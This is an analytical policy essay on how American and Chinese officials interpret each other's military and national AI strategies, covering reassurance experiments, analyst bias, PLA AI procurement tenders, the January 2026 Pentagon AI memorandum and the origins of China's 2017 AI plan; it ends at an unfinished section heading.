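Powers and Strange (2023) asked in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* what a rising country can do to look harmless. In 2021 they surveyed 813 people at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 volunteers from the general public. Everyone read about an unnamed, fast-growing country that was not a democracy. In some versions it followed accepted practice in foreign aid, and in others it broke the rules and enriched foreign elites. Its leaders also either said they were satisfied with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund or demanded more power in them.

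The country's conduct made a large difference:

| Percentage agreeing that the country | Professionals, good aid | Professionals, bad aid | Public, good aid | Public, bad aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threatens US national security | 30 | 56 | 26 | 43 |
| will try to change international rules in ways that hurt the United States | 43 | 71 | 37 | 56 |

When the country broke the rules on aid, about 56 per cent of the professionals saw a threat whatever its leaders said. Speeches expressing satisfaction helped only when the country followed the rules, lowering the share who saw a threat by 15 percentage points among both professionals and the public. Even then, the speeches did not make either group more willing to give the country a larger say in international bodies.

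Powers and Strange chose foreign aid because donors broadly agree on what good behaviour is. They thought information technology would be harder to study because it lacks settled rules, as AI does. If the American and Chinese governments have never agreed on what good conduct in AI is, an American reader cannot easily check China's promises about AI governance against its record, so peaceful language about AI may reassure people less than it did in this experiment. The experiment also left the country unnamed, which kept respondents' existing opinions of China out of their answers.

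### Abbe's advice and "security dilemma sensibility"

The best-known case for learning to see a rival's fear is *The Security Dilemma* (2008), by the British scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler. They called for "security dilemma sensibility", the intention and ability to understand the complicated motives behind another state's military policy, including fear and one's own part in causing it. Policymakers with this sensibility must also act on what they understand. Gorbachev is a favourite example because he came to accept that Soviet forces frightened the West and then changed those forces. Van Jackson applies the idea to the present rivalry in APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, and partly blames the confrontation on both sides' unwillingness to take a "relational view" of each other.

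Abbe, a psychologist who teaches American officers, agrees that they must understand how China sees them but worries more about the effects of trying. In Abbe's account of the research, perspective-taking strengthens whatever relationship already exists. It helps partners find common interests but makes competitors more aware of threats, more defensive and more willing to deceive. In an experiment with students in Zhejiang province, taking a partner's perspective made them send more money under cooperative conditions and less under competitive ones.

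Abbe also thinks Americans and Chinese make different mistakes. Americans tend to project their own view onto others and to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances. In one task, a "director" who could not see all the objects told participants which ones to move. 65 per cent of the American participants moved a wrong object or had to ask which one was meant, but only one Chinese participant did. Chinese observers seem better at allowing for another person's view, but they start from a more hostile view of the United States, and their skill may apply mainly to friends.

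The cultural part of this argument is the weakest. Moving objects in a grid is very different from interpreting a State Council plan, and a similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants. Abbe also cites a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 mental tasks that found very few differences. The reaction to the Belgrade bombing shows that a habit of considering circumstances, if Chinese observers have one, does not stop them from seeing hostile intent.

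Abbe wants officers to practise "perspective seeking", which means gathering information about what the other side thinks and using it to test their own assumptions. This advice does not depend on the cultural argument. Abbe differs most from the usual appeal for empathy here, and Landau-Wells's results support the change, since effort alone did not produce accuracy.

None of the experiments refutes Booth and Wheeler, who had in mind a skill that leaders develop over years and act on. A prompt in an online survey tests only a minimal version of it. But a reader who follows their approach and looks for fear in a rival's strategy will usually find some, and may excuse real aggression, as British leaders did in the 1930s. Abbe partly avoids this risk by accepting that the hostile interpretation may fit the facts best, and asking only that leaders consider the alternatives and have a reason for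 rejecting them.

### Whether officials react like the public

Most of these experiments tested ordinary people, not the officials who write intelligence assessments. In 2022 Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. In Powers and Strange's study, the responses of professionals and volunteers shifted in the same directions, though professionals reacted more strongly to bad conduct. It is therefore reasonable to expect officials to share the basic biases.

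The size of an effect may not be the same among intelligence analysts, though, because think-tank staff have no secret intelligence and do not have to defend their answers to a minister. No experiment described here gave working analysts a real AI strategy and a week to study it. Expertise could protect them from a crude misreading, or it could give them more material for defending an old opinion.

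Career pressure can also bias what officials write. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found more variety of opinion than critics of a Washington consensus expect, but many participants complained of "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed noted instances of professional pressure. An analyst may privately think a sentence in a Chinese plan is harmless but call it alarming because that is safer professionally, and training in perspective-taking would not fix this.

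### Correctives for analysts

Competing teams of analysts are the best-known corrective for bias, but they have a poor record. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strategy. Team B's members were chosen for their pessimism about Soviet aims, so the exercise replaced one set of assumptions with another. They overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes, and when they found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that it might have deployed one already. A fairer design would give teams with opposite starting views the same documents and ask them to identify the sentences they interpret differently.

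Teams can also harden first impressions. Kertzer and colleagues found in a large experiment that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. Analysts should therefore write down their own estimates before they meet as a team. Some direct evidence supports averaging these estimates. David Mandel and colleagues (2018) found that intelligence analysts who had learned a standard method of comparing competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not. Correcting inconsistencies in the analysts' probabilities and then averaging them reduced errors much more than the method did.

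Indirect evidence supports stating in advance what would change one's mind. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave students mixed research on the death penalty. Students who were told to be fair still favoured the studies that supported their opinions. The bias largely disappeared among students who had to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. In medicine, 57 per cent of the large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute reported a benefit before researchers had to register in advance which outcomes they would measure, compared with 8 per cent afterwards, although other changes may have contributed.

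Before China's next AI plan appears, an analyst could similarly write down which provisions would raise the estimate of hostile intent, which would lower it, and by roughly how much. If every provision listed would raise it, a supervisor can see the problem in advance.

Slowing down is another easy measure, and Abbe recommends it because time pressure and fatigue push people towards automatic judgements. In another experiment, about a future crisis over Taiwan, Pomeroy found that Americans under time pressure were more likely to regard China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions. An AI strategy is seldom so urgent that its first reader has to brief a minister the same day.

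There is less evidence for cultural training. Abbe wants to revive an army course at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that until 2020 taught officers to think like an adversary, but concedes that earlier programmes of this kind mostly counted attendance, if they measured anything. The training may well have worked, but the army did not collect evidence of it.

Scoring past predictions has the strongest evidence. A common measure is the Brier score,

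$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An analyst who gives an 80 per cent chance that China will publish binding rules on military AI by a certain date scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. An analyst who says 55 per cent scores about 0.20 or 0.30. One result proves little, but over a hundred forecasts the averages show who is overconfident.

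From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran a forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different conditions and found that brief training in probability and working in teams each made them more accurate. Teamwork may have helped because these forecasters got regular feedback on their scores. Scoring forecasts also works with professionals. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) graded 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them quite accurate and, if anything, too cautious.

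Nobody can score a judgement of intent directly, because there is no date on which a government's true aims become known. Analysts have to score predictions of the actions they think each intention implies, such as a budget increase, a new weapons test or an offer of talks. Someone could be very accurate at predicting when Chinese ministries will issue regulations and still be wrong about what China would do with a decisive lead in AI.

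## Checking military AI documents against purchases and use

Scoring a forecast about a rival requires checking what the rival did. Military AI strategies suit this kind of check because armed forces have to buy equipment and train with it before they can use it, and each step can leave public evidence.

The analyst first lists what a document promises and removes any promise that no evidence could show was broken. "Building a world-class military" is too vague to check, but a promise to give soldiers new AI models within 30 days of their release can be checked. The analyst then looks for funding, orders, exercises and operations that match each promise. Because a search for matches alone will nearly always find some, the analyst should also record promises with no match and purchases that no strategy mentioned.

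| Evidence | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | How much leaders want to spend | What the money will buy, and whether the legislature will grant it |
| Tender (a public request for bids) | What a unit wants, and how soon | Secret purchases, and whether anyone delivered a working product |
| Contract award | Who agreed to supply it | Whether it worked and reached the troops |
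| Exercise or parade | That some equipment exists | Rehearsal, and failures off camera |
| Operation | Use under real conditions | How much the AI contributed, since the military using it decides what to disclose |

### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its plan for AI "intelligentization". In 2020 Xi Jinping described it as the last of three steps. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers, informatization connects those weapons and collects data from them, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

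For some years foreign analysts had little but theory to go on. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it, though one theorist they read predicted that *Star Wars* would become a reality.

Researchers now have much more evidence of what PLA units want. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select the tenders from a larger collection and translate them. They then read a large share themselves, referring to the Chinese originals, and focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

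The tenders cover every domain of warfare. Some units wanted software that would forecast political tensions and social unrest from news and social media. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many asked for better ways to find submarines and track ships, and others for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit. One tender was for a deepfake system that would draw on material in at least ten languages, and another was for software to detect deepfakes.

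These PLA requests to companies match the 2017 plan, which six years earlier had called for AI to support command decisions and defence equipment. Probasco and colleagues conclude that Beijing is backing its words with concrete steps. But most of the steps are small. Budgets are relatively low, many deadlines are only three to six months away, and none of the tenders is for a major weapons system. The researchers think many of the tenders are for experiments, which the PLA may not expect to succeed.

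The figure of 9,000 also needs some care because it includes data collection and any hardware that may support AI. It mixes notices of an intention to buy with actual tenders, so one project could appear more than once. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count tenders by purpose, because many were too vague or had several purposes. Their finding that the PLA emphasises countering American strengths at sea and in space is therefore based on careful reading rather than a count. The tenders have since disappeared from the internet and the researchers withheld their citations, so others can't easily check the quotations.

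Translation is also a problem. Several of the space tenders ask for 目标检测, literally "target detection". The phrase can refer to choosing something to attack, but it is also the ordinary Chinese term for software that finds objects in an image. Probasco and colleagues note the ambiguity and say they leaned towards including doubtful cases.

Contract awards are stronger evidence than tenders because a supplier has agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers the same two years and reports 2,857 AI-related award notices, with 1,560 different organisations among the winners. Comparing the award and tender totals doesn't give a success rate for tenders, since the two collections contain different kinds of notice. The awards show that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of suppliers, which is better evidence about military-civil fusion than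 how often officials use the phrase.

### What Chinese military writers doubt

The PLA's purchases show what it wants, and readers can learn what worries its officers and researchers from its publications. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published in 2023. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel writing in an American military journal, found that 132 of them discussed military AI. The use they discussed most was decision-making (40 articles), followed by unmanned weapons (27), influencing people's thinking (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

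Some of these writers were very ambitious for AI. One argued that it had beaten 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and could similarly overtake most commanders. Others objected that military data are incomplete, unlabelled and full of enemy deception, that language models give random answers on subjects outside their training data, and that humans will remain decisive for the foreseeable future. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers but is betting on AI anyway, in the belief that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. This conclusion assumes that the PLA holds a single view, but the articles could equally record an argument among officers.

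Wang and colleagues, at RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Much of this writing is about the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Two officers in an air defence brigade opposite Taiwan described software that would issue lists of targets, assign a weapon to each and close the kill chain "autonomously". The researchers also found complaints about a shortage of real combat data, commanders who don't understand AI, hidden backdoors, and models that generate false information. These worries are not new, since an earlier CSET review, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, collected Chinese experts' doubts from 59 articles published between 2020 and 2022.

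Some of the tenders look like attempts to fix the problems that the writers describe, so their doubts are not a sign that the PLA will buy less. Wang and colleagues cite a complaint about the lack of underwater data, and Probasco and colleagues found tenders to record ocean noise, salinity and temperature. The PLA has long criticised its officers for being unable to judge a situation or make independent decisions, and both studies connect this criticism with its interest in software that advises commanders.

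The two reviews of Chinese writing differ on how much it discusses risk. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond human control, and suggest that these may be blind spots. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers discussing both. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals, where someone writing about radar signals has no reason to mention escalation. Before reporting that a rival never discusses a subject, an analyst should check the publications where its officers would discuss it.

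There is much less evidence that the PLA uses AI than that it is interested in it. The clearest cases of use are in logistics, where army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to run warehouses. Wang and colleagues found only concepts in PLA publications for faster combat decisions and for groups of AI systems that work together. They do mention a January 2026 state television programme about tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, but those tests don't establish that a military unit could do this while an enemy jams its signals.

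The September 2025 military parade in Beijing is similarly limited as evidence. *PLA Daily* drew attention to its "unmanned intelligent forces", and the vehicles were real, but *People's Daily* also counted the use of simulations to rehearse the parade as an example of intelligentization. Organisational changes are harder to stage than a parade. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and a year later it gave the force a university, which suggests a long-term commitment.

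If public sources don't mention combat uses of AI, those uses could be secret or could not exist. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judged that nobody can accurately measure from open sources how far China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has built AI into its forces.

### The American strategy of January 2026

Chinese analysts have a much more direct text to work with. On 9 January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Despite its title, it is a memorandum that gives orders within one department. Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first", which means redesigning their work as if today's AI had existed from the start. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

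The memorandum sets up seven Pace-Setting Projects:

- **Swarm Forge** brings elite units and technology companies together to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to help plan campaigns and manage battles.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds AI simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
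- **Project Grant** would change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth did not explain.
- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** applies AI agents to office work.

The memorandum mentions "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but never names China, though American readers took it to mean China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* presents the strategy as one side of a contest to spread AI through each country's forces faster, and warns that the strategy will fail if offices refuse to share data or to approve software quickly.

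Hegseth attached deadlines to many of his orders, which makes them unusually easy to check:

| Promise | Deadline | Public evidence by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI models for all staff, at every level of secrecy | None | 1.3 million users, and agreements with eight companies for secret networks |
| Contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI | 8 July 2026 | Press reports of a Google agreement covering "any lawful government purpose" |
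| First demonstration of each project | 9 July 2026 | None required, because the projects report to senior officials |

A match does not always mean that the strategy caused the result. GenAI.mil opened about a month before Hegseth signed the memorandum, so its popularity is partly evidence of an earlier decision. Hegseth ordered a budget review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A Chinese observer will probably count more American exercises with AI in the next few years, and some of the increase will come from commanders protecting their budgets. A classified annex covers further projects, which outsiders can't check.

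### How Chinese readers checked it

*Drawing the Line* (2026), a Fudan University essay by Zhang Aoran, uses much the same method from the Chinese side. Zhang quotes the strategy's press release, notes its stress on speed, and then turns to contracts, money and operations. The Trump administration had asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that forces using the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and helps choose targets, dealt with 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to press reports, American forces also used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

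The essay is more careful in places than propaganda would be. Zhang declined to blame AI for a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 165 people, because the public evidence did not show that an AI system had caused it. Zhang also argued that both countries share the risks of faster decisions. But the essay's sources have weaknesses. It cites a budget request, which may not be funded, and nearly all its evidence comes from American officials and Western news agencies. Zhang also misdates CSET's study of contract awards to April 2026, seven months after it came out.

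Zhang worries mainly about accountability. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Zhang notes that buying from eight companies makes it harder for any one of them to impose limits. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) describes a more gleeful reaction in the Chinese media, where commentators observed that Washington was now compelling companies to serve the military, as it had long accused Beijing of doing. The Atlantic Council thinks much of this commentary was meant for Chinese audiences, but that the contradiction is real.

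### The "Terminator" warning

On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and about American operations in Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could lead to a loss of control, and that the dystopia of the American film *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

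The ministry published the answer in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ. In English, Jiang said that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text has only the broader principle that humans should lead in military uses of AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put the stronger wording in its first sentence, so foreign readers could quote a commitment missing from the Chinese text. The Chinese text also accuses unnamed countries of seeking 绝对军事霸权, "absolute military hegemony", which the ministry softened in English to "absolute military dominance". Because "Military AI Dominance" is Hegseth's slogan, the English version sounds more like a reply to the strategy than the Chinese one does.

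Six weeks later, *PLA Daily* drew a different lesson from the same war. Its 23 April commentary, reported by Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, argued that AI had for the first time played a part in the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence to assessing results. It called a rapid shift to AI in combat "inevitable" and urged the PLA to speed up.

The two positions are compatible, although an American reader could call them hypocritical. Jiang objected to AI without limits, and a military can want AI quickly while keeping humans in charge. Jiang was also speaking to foreign governments, while the newspaper was written for Chinese soldiers. The commentary is still the better guide to what the PLA will buy, because it agrees with the tenders. *PLA Daily* writers had been recommending AI for command since at least 2023, so the war was a new argument for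 something they already wanted.

It is less clear how much the war proved. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons, but the information came from senior American officials, who had reason to promote the system. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how many of the 13,000 targets human analysts would have found without it.

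### Text or operations

The operations seem to have done more than the strategy to shape what Chinese officials and military writers said in public. The question to Jiang mentioned two military campaigns and a contract dispute, and *PLA Daily* wrote about a war. On 3 March the foreign ministry had also responded to press reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grids (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). This fits Katagiri and Min's finding from the Berlin files that actions affected American perceptions more than messages did.

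The strategy still mattered indirectly. Hegseth had ordered the department to use models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses, which led to the quarrel with Anthropic. When the journalist later asked Jiang about "unrestricted" use, he or she left out the word "lawful". A Chinese analyst who had read the memorandum in January could have predicted the dispute and would have known that the Pentagon was claiming somewhat less freedom than the question implied.

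Scholars pay more attention to the texts themselves. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in a paper on the logic of Trump's second-term AI strategy, cite research on the wording of American strategies that found them more adversarial than before. Spokesmen mostly answer questions about the news, so their remarks may overstate how much operations influence the government. Officials could have studied the memorandum for weeks without mentioning it.

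### Priorities, pace and aims

Purchases and operations are good evidence of priorities. It is hard to argue that intelligentization is only a slogan after 9,000 tenders, or that "AI-first" is one after the Iran operations. They are also some evidence of pace, though mostly the pace of buying. A three-month deadline in a Chinese tender shows that a unit is in a hurry, but the product may not work or may never leave the laboratory.

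China's tenders for technology to detect submarines reveal little about its aims. China would want to find American submarines whether it planned to invade Taiwan or only feared the submarines. Suppose that 95 per cent of expansionist states in its position would publish such tenders, and 90 per cent of states seeking only security. The tenders would then raise a 40 per cent estimate that China is expansionist to about 41 per cent.

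Some purchases are clearer evidence of a government's aims. A deepfake system that works in ten languages, or software that looks for weak points in another country's power grid, is harder to explain as self-defence than a sonar. But a government that believes its rival started first can still explain both as defensive. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking explained the reported grid project this way, calling it "a response to what's coming out of China".

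## Deciding whether one AI plan caused the next

Calling one government's AI plan "a response" to a rival's implies that the rival's plan caused it. If each plan in a series caused the next, the governments are in a spiral, and one could slow the other by changing its own plans. If not, softening a plan will achieve little, because the rival was going to publish its own anyway. Publication order can't settle this, since nearly every strategy comes out after another government's.

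Five tests help:

1. *Timing.* Did the later drafters have time to read the earlier plan and react? A national plan takes months to write and clear, so a gap of a few days counts against a direct response.
2. *Explicit citation.* Do the later drafters mention the earlier plan, or describe it closely enough for readers to recognise it?
3. *Testimony from drafters.* Has anyone who worked on the later plan explained why the government wanted it? Outside experts can only infer.
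4. *Fear rather than imitation.* Governments sometimes copy a foreign plan because it looks like a good idea. In a spiral, the second government acts because it feels threatened.
5. *What would have appeared anyway.* How far had the government got before the earlier plan came out?

Some rough arithmetic helps with the fifth test. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the later plan appears by a certain date, given the earlier one, and $p_0$ the probability that it would have appeared by then without it. If the earlier plan can only encourage the later one, and no third event prompted both, the chance that the later plan owes its appearance by that date to the earlier one is

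$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a government had a 90 per cent chance of publishing a plan after its rival did, and would have had a 75 per cent chance without the rival's plan. If it did publish, the chance that the rival's plan was the cause is (0.90 − 0.75)/0.90, or one in six. This formula assumes that nothing else prompted both plans. That assumption often fails for AI, because a technical breakthrough can lead two governments to write plans at the same time, and the formula then overstates the earlier plan's effect. It also leaves out any effect on the later plan's tone or size.

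### The American reports and the 2017 plan

In the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published three reports on AI. The first two, a general survey with recommendations for federal agencies and a strategy for publicly funded research, came out in October 2016. The third, on automation and jobs, followed in December. According to *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, a 2017 CNAS op-ed, all three concluded that machine learning would transform both the economy and national security.

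China's State Council approved the 2017 plan on 8 July and published it on 20 July. China Justice Observer (2017) summarised its technical goals, which the State Council paired with targets for the size of the core AI industry:

| Year | Technical goal | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory | Over 400 billion yuan |
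| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications generally world-leading | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The 2030 figure was worth about $150 billion, the number that American newspapers quoted.

In *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, Metz (2018) called China's plan "remarkably similar" to the Obama reports. Both governments wanted to fund long-term research, train more specialists, develop technical standards and prepare for AI's effects on jobs, law and safety, though the Americans set no targets for the size of the industry. Almost any government writing about AI in those years would have covered research, training and standards, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying. Shared oddities would be stronger evidence, like the hobbyist's phrases that revealed the origin of the "parasite satellite" story.

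Elsa Kania, who helped to translate the plan, told Metz that the American documents of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. The dates allow this, but other candidates fit them too:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" plan includes support for leading AI companies |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go |
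| May 2016 | China's economic planning ministry issues a three-year AI plan |
| October and December 2016 | The White House publishes its three reports |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie of China, the world's top player |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the 2017 plan |

The three-year plan of May 2016 is the hardest fact to reconcile with Kania's view. Its Chinese text already set a goal for the country's AI technology and industry to be in step with the rest of the world by 2018. A year later the State Council set a similar goal for 2020, though with a higher standard, "the world's advanced level". If the American reports had alarmed the drafters, one might have expected them to bring the date forward.

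The citation evidence linking the Obama reports to China's 2017 AI plan is suggestive. The plan's drafters wrote in the Chinese text that the major developed countries were hurrying out AI plans and policies, but they named no country. The United States fits the description, but so do Canada and Japan, which had both announced AI strategies by the spring of 2017. Gregory Allen reported in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese government bodies routinely translate and circulate American government reports on AI. The drafters had therefore very probably read the Obama reports, but that doesn't show that the reports led them to start writing.

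Kania was an outside expert and hedged her remark with "seemingly". People closer to the drafting point to an earlier start. Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), who took part in various stages of the plan, date it "2015–2030" in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*. An author note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online credits Pan Yunhe, the engineer who chaired the plan's advisory committee, with proposing a study called "AI 2.0 in China" and with a pivotal role in drafting the plan. Participants have a reason to present a national plan as home-grown. American critics also had a reason to call it a copy, because Metz's article and the op-ed came out when AI experts were complaining that the Trump administration had neglected Obama's reports, and the claim that China had taken American advice more seriously than Washington had supported their complaint.

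### AlphaGo

A rival explanation for China's 2017 AI plan is that AlphaGo's victories at Go shocked Chinese leaders into action. Quartz reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI said the Go defeats played a role in the State Council's ambitions. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Council on Foreign Relations both later called Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans in 1957.

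AlphaGo's influence is plausible, but fewer independent sources support it than it seems. Quartz and CNAS (2017) relied on the same two unnamed professors, who had spoken to the *New York Times*, and Axios also took the Sputnik comparison from the *Times*.

Of the two matches, only Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 came early enough that it could have prompted the plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee pointed out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game, but a plan for the whole Chinese government takes longer than that to prepare. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, the *New York Times* was already reporting in May 2017, from two professors whom the government had consulted, that China was preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative. Ke's defeat may have won the plan more attention.

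In May 2016, the White House announced the workshops that led to the Obama administration's AI reports, and China released its three-year AI plan. Both governments may have been reacting to the same progress in machine learning rather than to each other.

Chinese companies had their own reasons to invest in AI. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had done so well before the plan, and Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich wrote for New America in February 2018 that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. When the science ministry named the three companies and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a "National Team", it assigned each company a field it already worked in, and officials seemed keen to take the credit.

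The drafters seem to have been motivated by both fear and ambition. In the opening pages, they described a more complicated security situation and foreign attempts to control the new technology, but they also wrote of a major strategic opportunity and of building a first-mover advantage.

The American reports probably influenced what the Chinese drafters covered and may have sped them up, but China would very likely have produced a national AI plan without them. If the main shock was AlphaGo, a foreign company's product, then it influenced China more than any foreign government's document did, and softer wording from Washington would have made no difference.

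### How Washington read the 2017 plan

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduced the plan as an "important aspirational document", but many American readers paid little attention to the word "aspirational". Metz reported that technologists saw a direct challenge to the American lead and compared the effort to the Apollo moon programme. Others treated the goals as achievements, and Triolo and Goodrich complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already surpassed the United States or was leading the world in AI.

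Their correction focused on what China lacked. It had fewer than a dozen universities with advanced AI programmes, compared with many dozens in the United States. Its big technology companies ran their AI on foreign chips. The only Chinese graphics processor maker backed by the national chip fund was developing a military product at least ten years behind the best. Earlier national campaigns for big data and the "internet of things" had also appeared to fizzle out.

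Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and found that American commentary differed greatly from what he saw as the facts. He agreed that China was weak in chips, and added that it had 977 top AI researchers to America's 5,518, according to a Tsinghua University report. But the same report ranked China first in research papers, patents and venture capital, and concluded that it was in a race of "two giants" with the United States. Allen thought China had reached the top group.

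Chinese sources disagreed about whether China was ahead. In January 2018, the Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government connections, said China was still behind in private investment and patents. A few months later, Tsinghua's researchers ranked China first on both, among other measures. An American could therefore have quoted a respectable Chinese source to argue either that China had overtaken the United States or that it hadn't.

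Allen's account of Chinese intentions was mixed too. Officials told him they feared an arms race and accidental escalation, but most leaders thought military AI was inevitable and were pursuing it hard. He didn't take this as proof of bad faith, since countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of China's support in April 2018 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which it defined so narrowly that a ban would have had almost no effect. Reports that China had overtaken the United States overstated its abilities, but correcting them didn't show that its aims were harmless.

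If China's 2017 plan caused an American one, it did so slowly. In February 2018, AI experts were still waiting for direction from the White House. Michael Kratsios, who was running its science office, insisted that their concerns were unfounded. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018, and Trump signed his first executive order on AI in February 2019, 19 months after the Chinese plan.

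### Companies and the "race"

Companies used the plan sooner than the White House did. The Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used the idea of a race with China from 2017 onwards.

Some American companies have cited competition with China to oppose regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook in 2018 about a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, with a warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

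Another reason to cite China was to win contracts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The *New Yorker* later reported that one official had concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

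The chronology sometimes shows that an argument about China came after the decision it was supposed to explain. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised Americans, on the day Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 can hardly have been the reason for the revocation, though it may have been a good argument for not reinstating the order.

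Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic argued that winning required tighter limits on selling chips to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology worldwide. Each recommendation suited the company's interests or its existing beliefs.

This evidence does not prove that lobbyists invented the rivalry. The lobbying record is better evidence of why race language spread than of whether it was true. Some lobbyists clearly believe what they say, the Pentagon had military reasons to want more AI, and the Chinese military was buying it too. People who worried about AI for other reasons also had funding. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported research centres and fellowships that influenced the Biden administration's policy on China and AI.

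### The two action plans of July 2025

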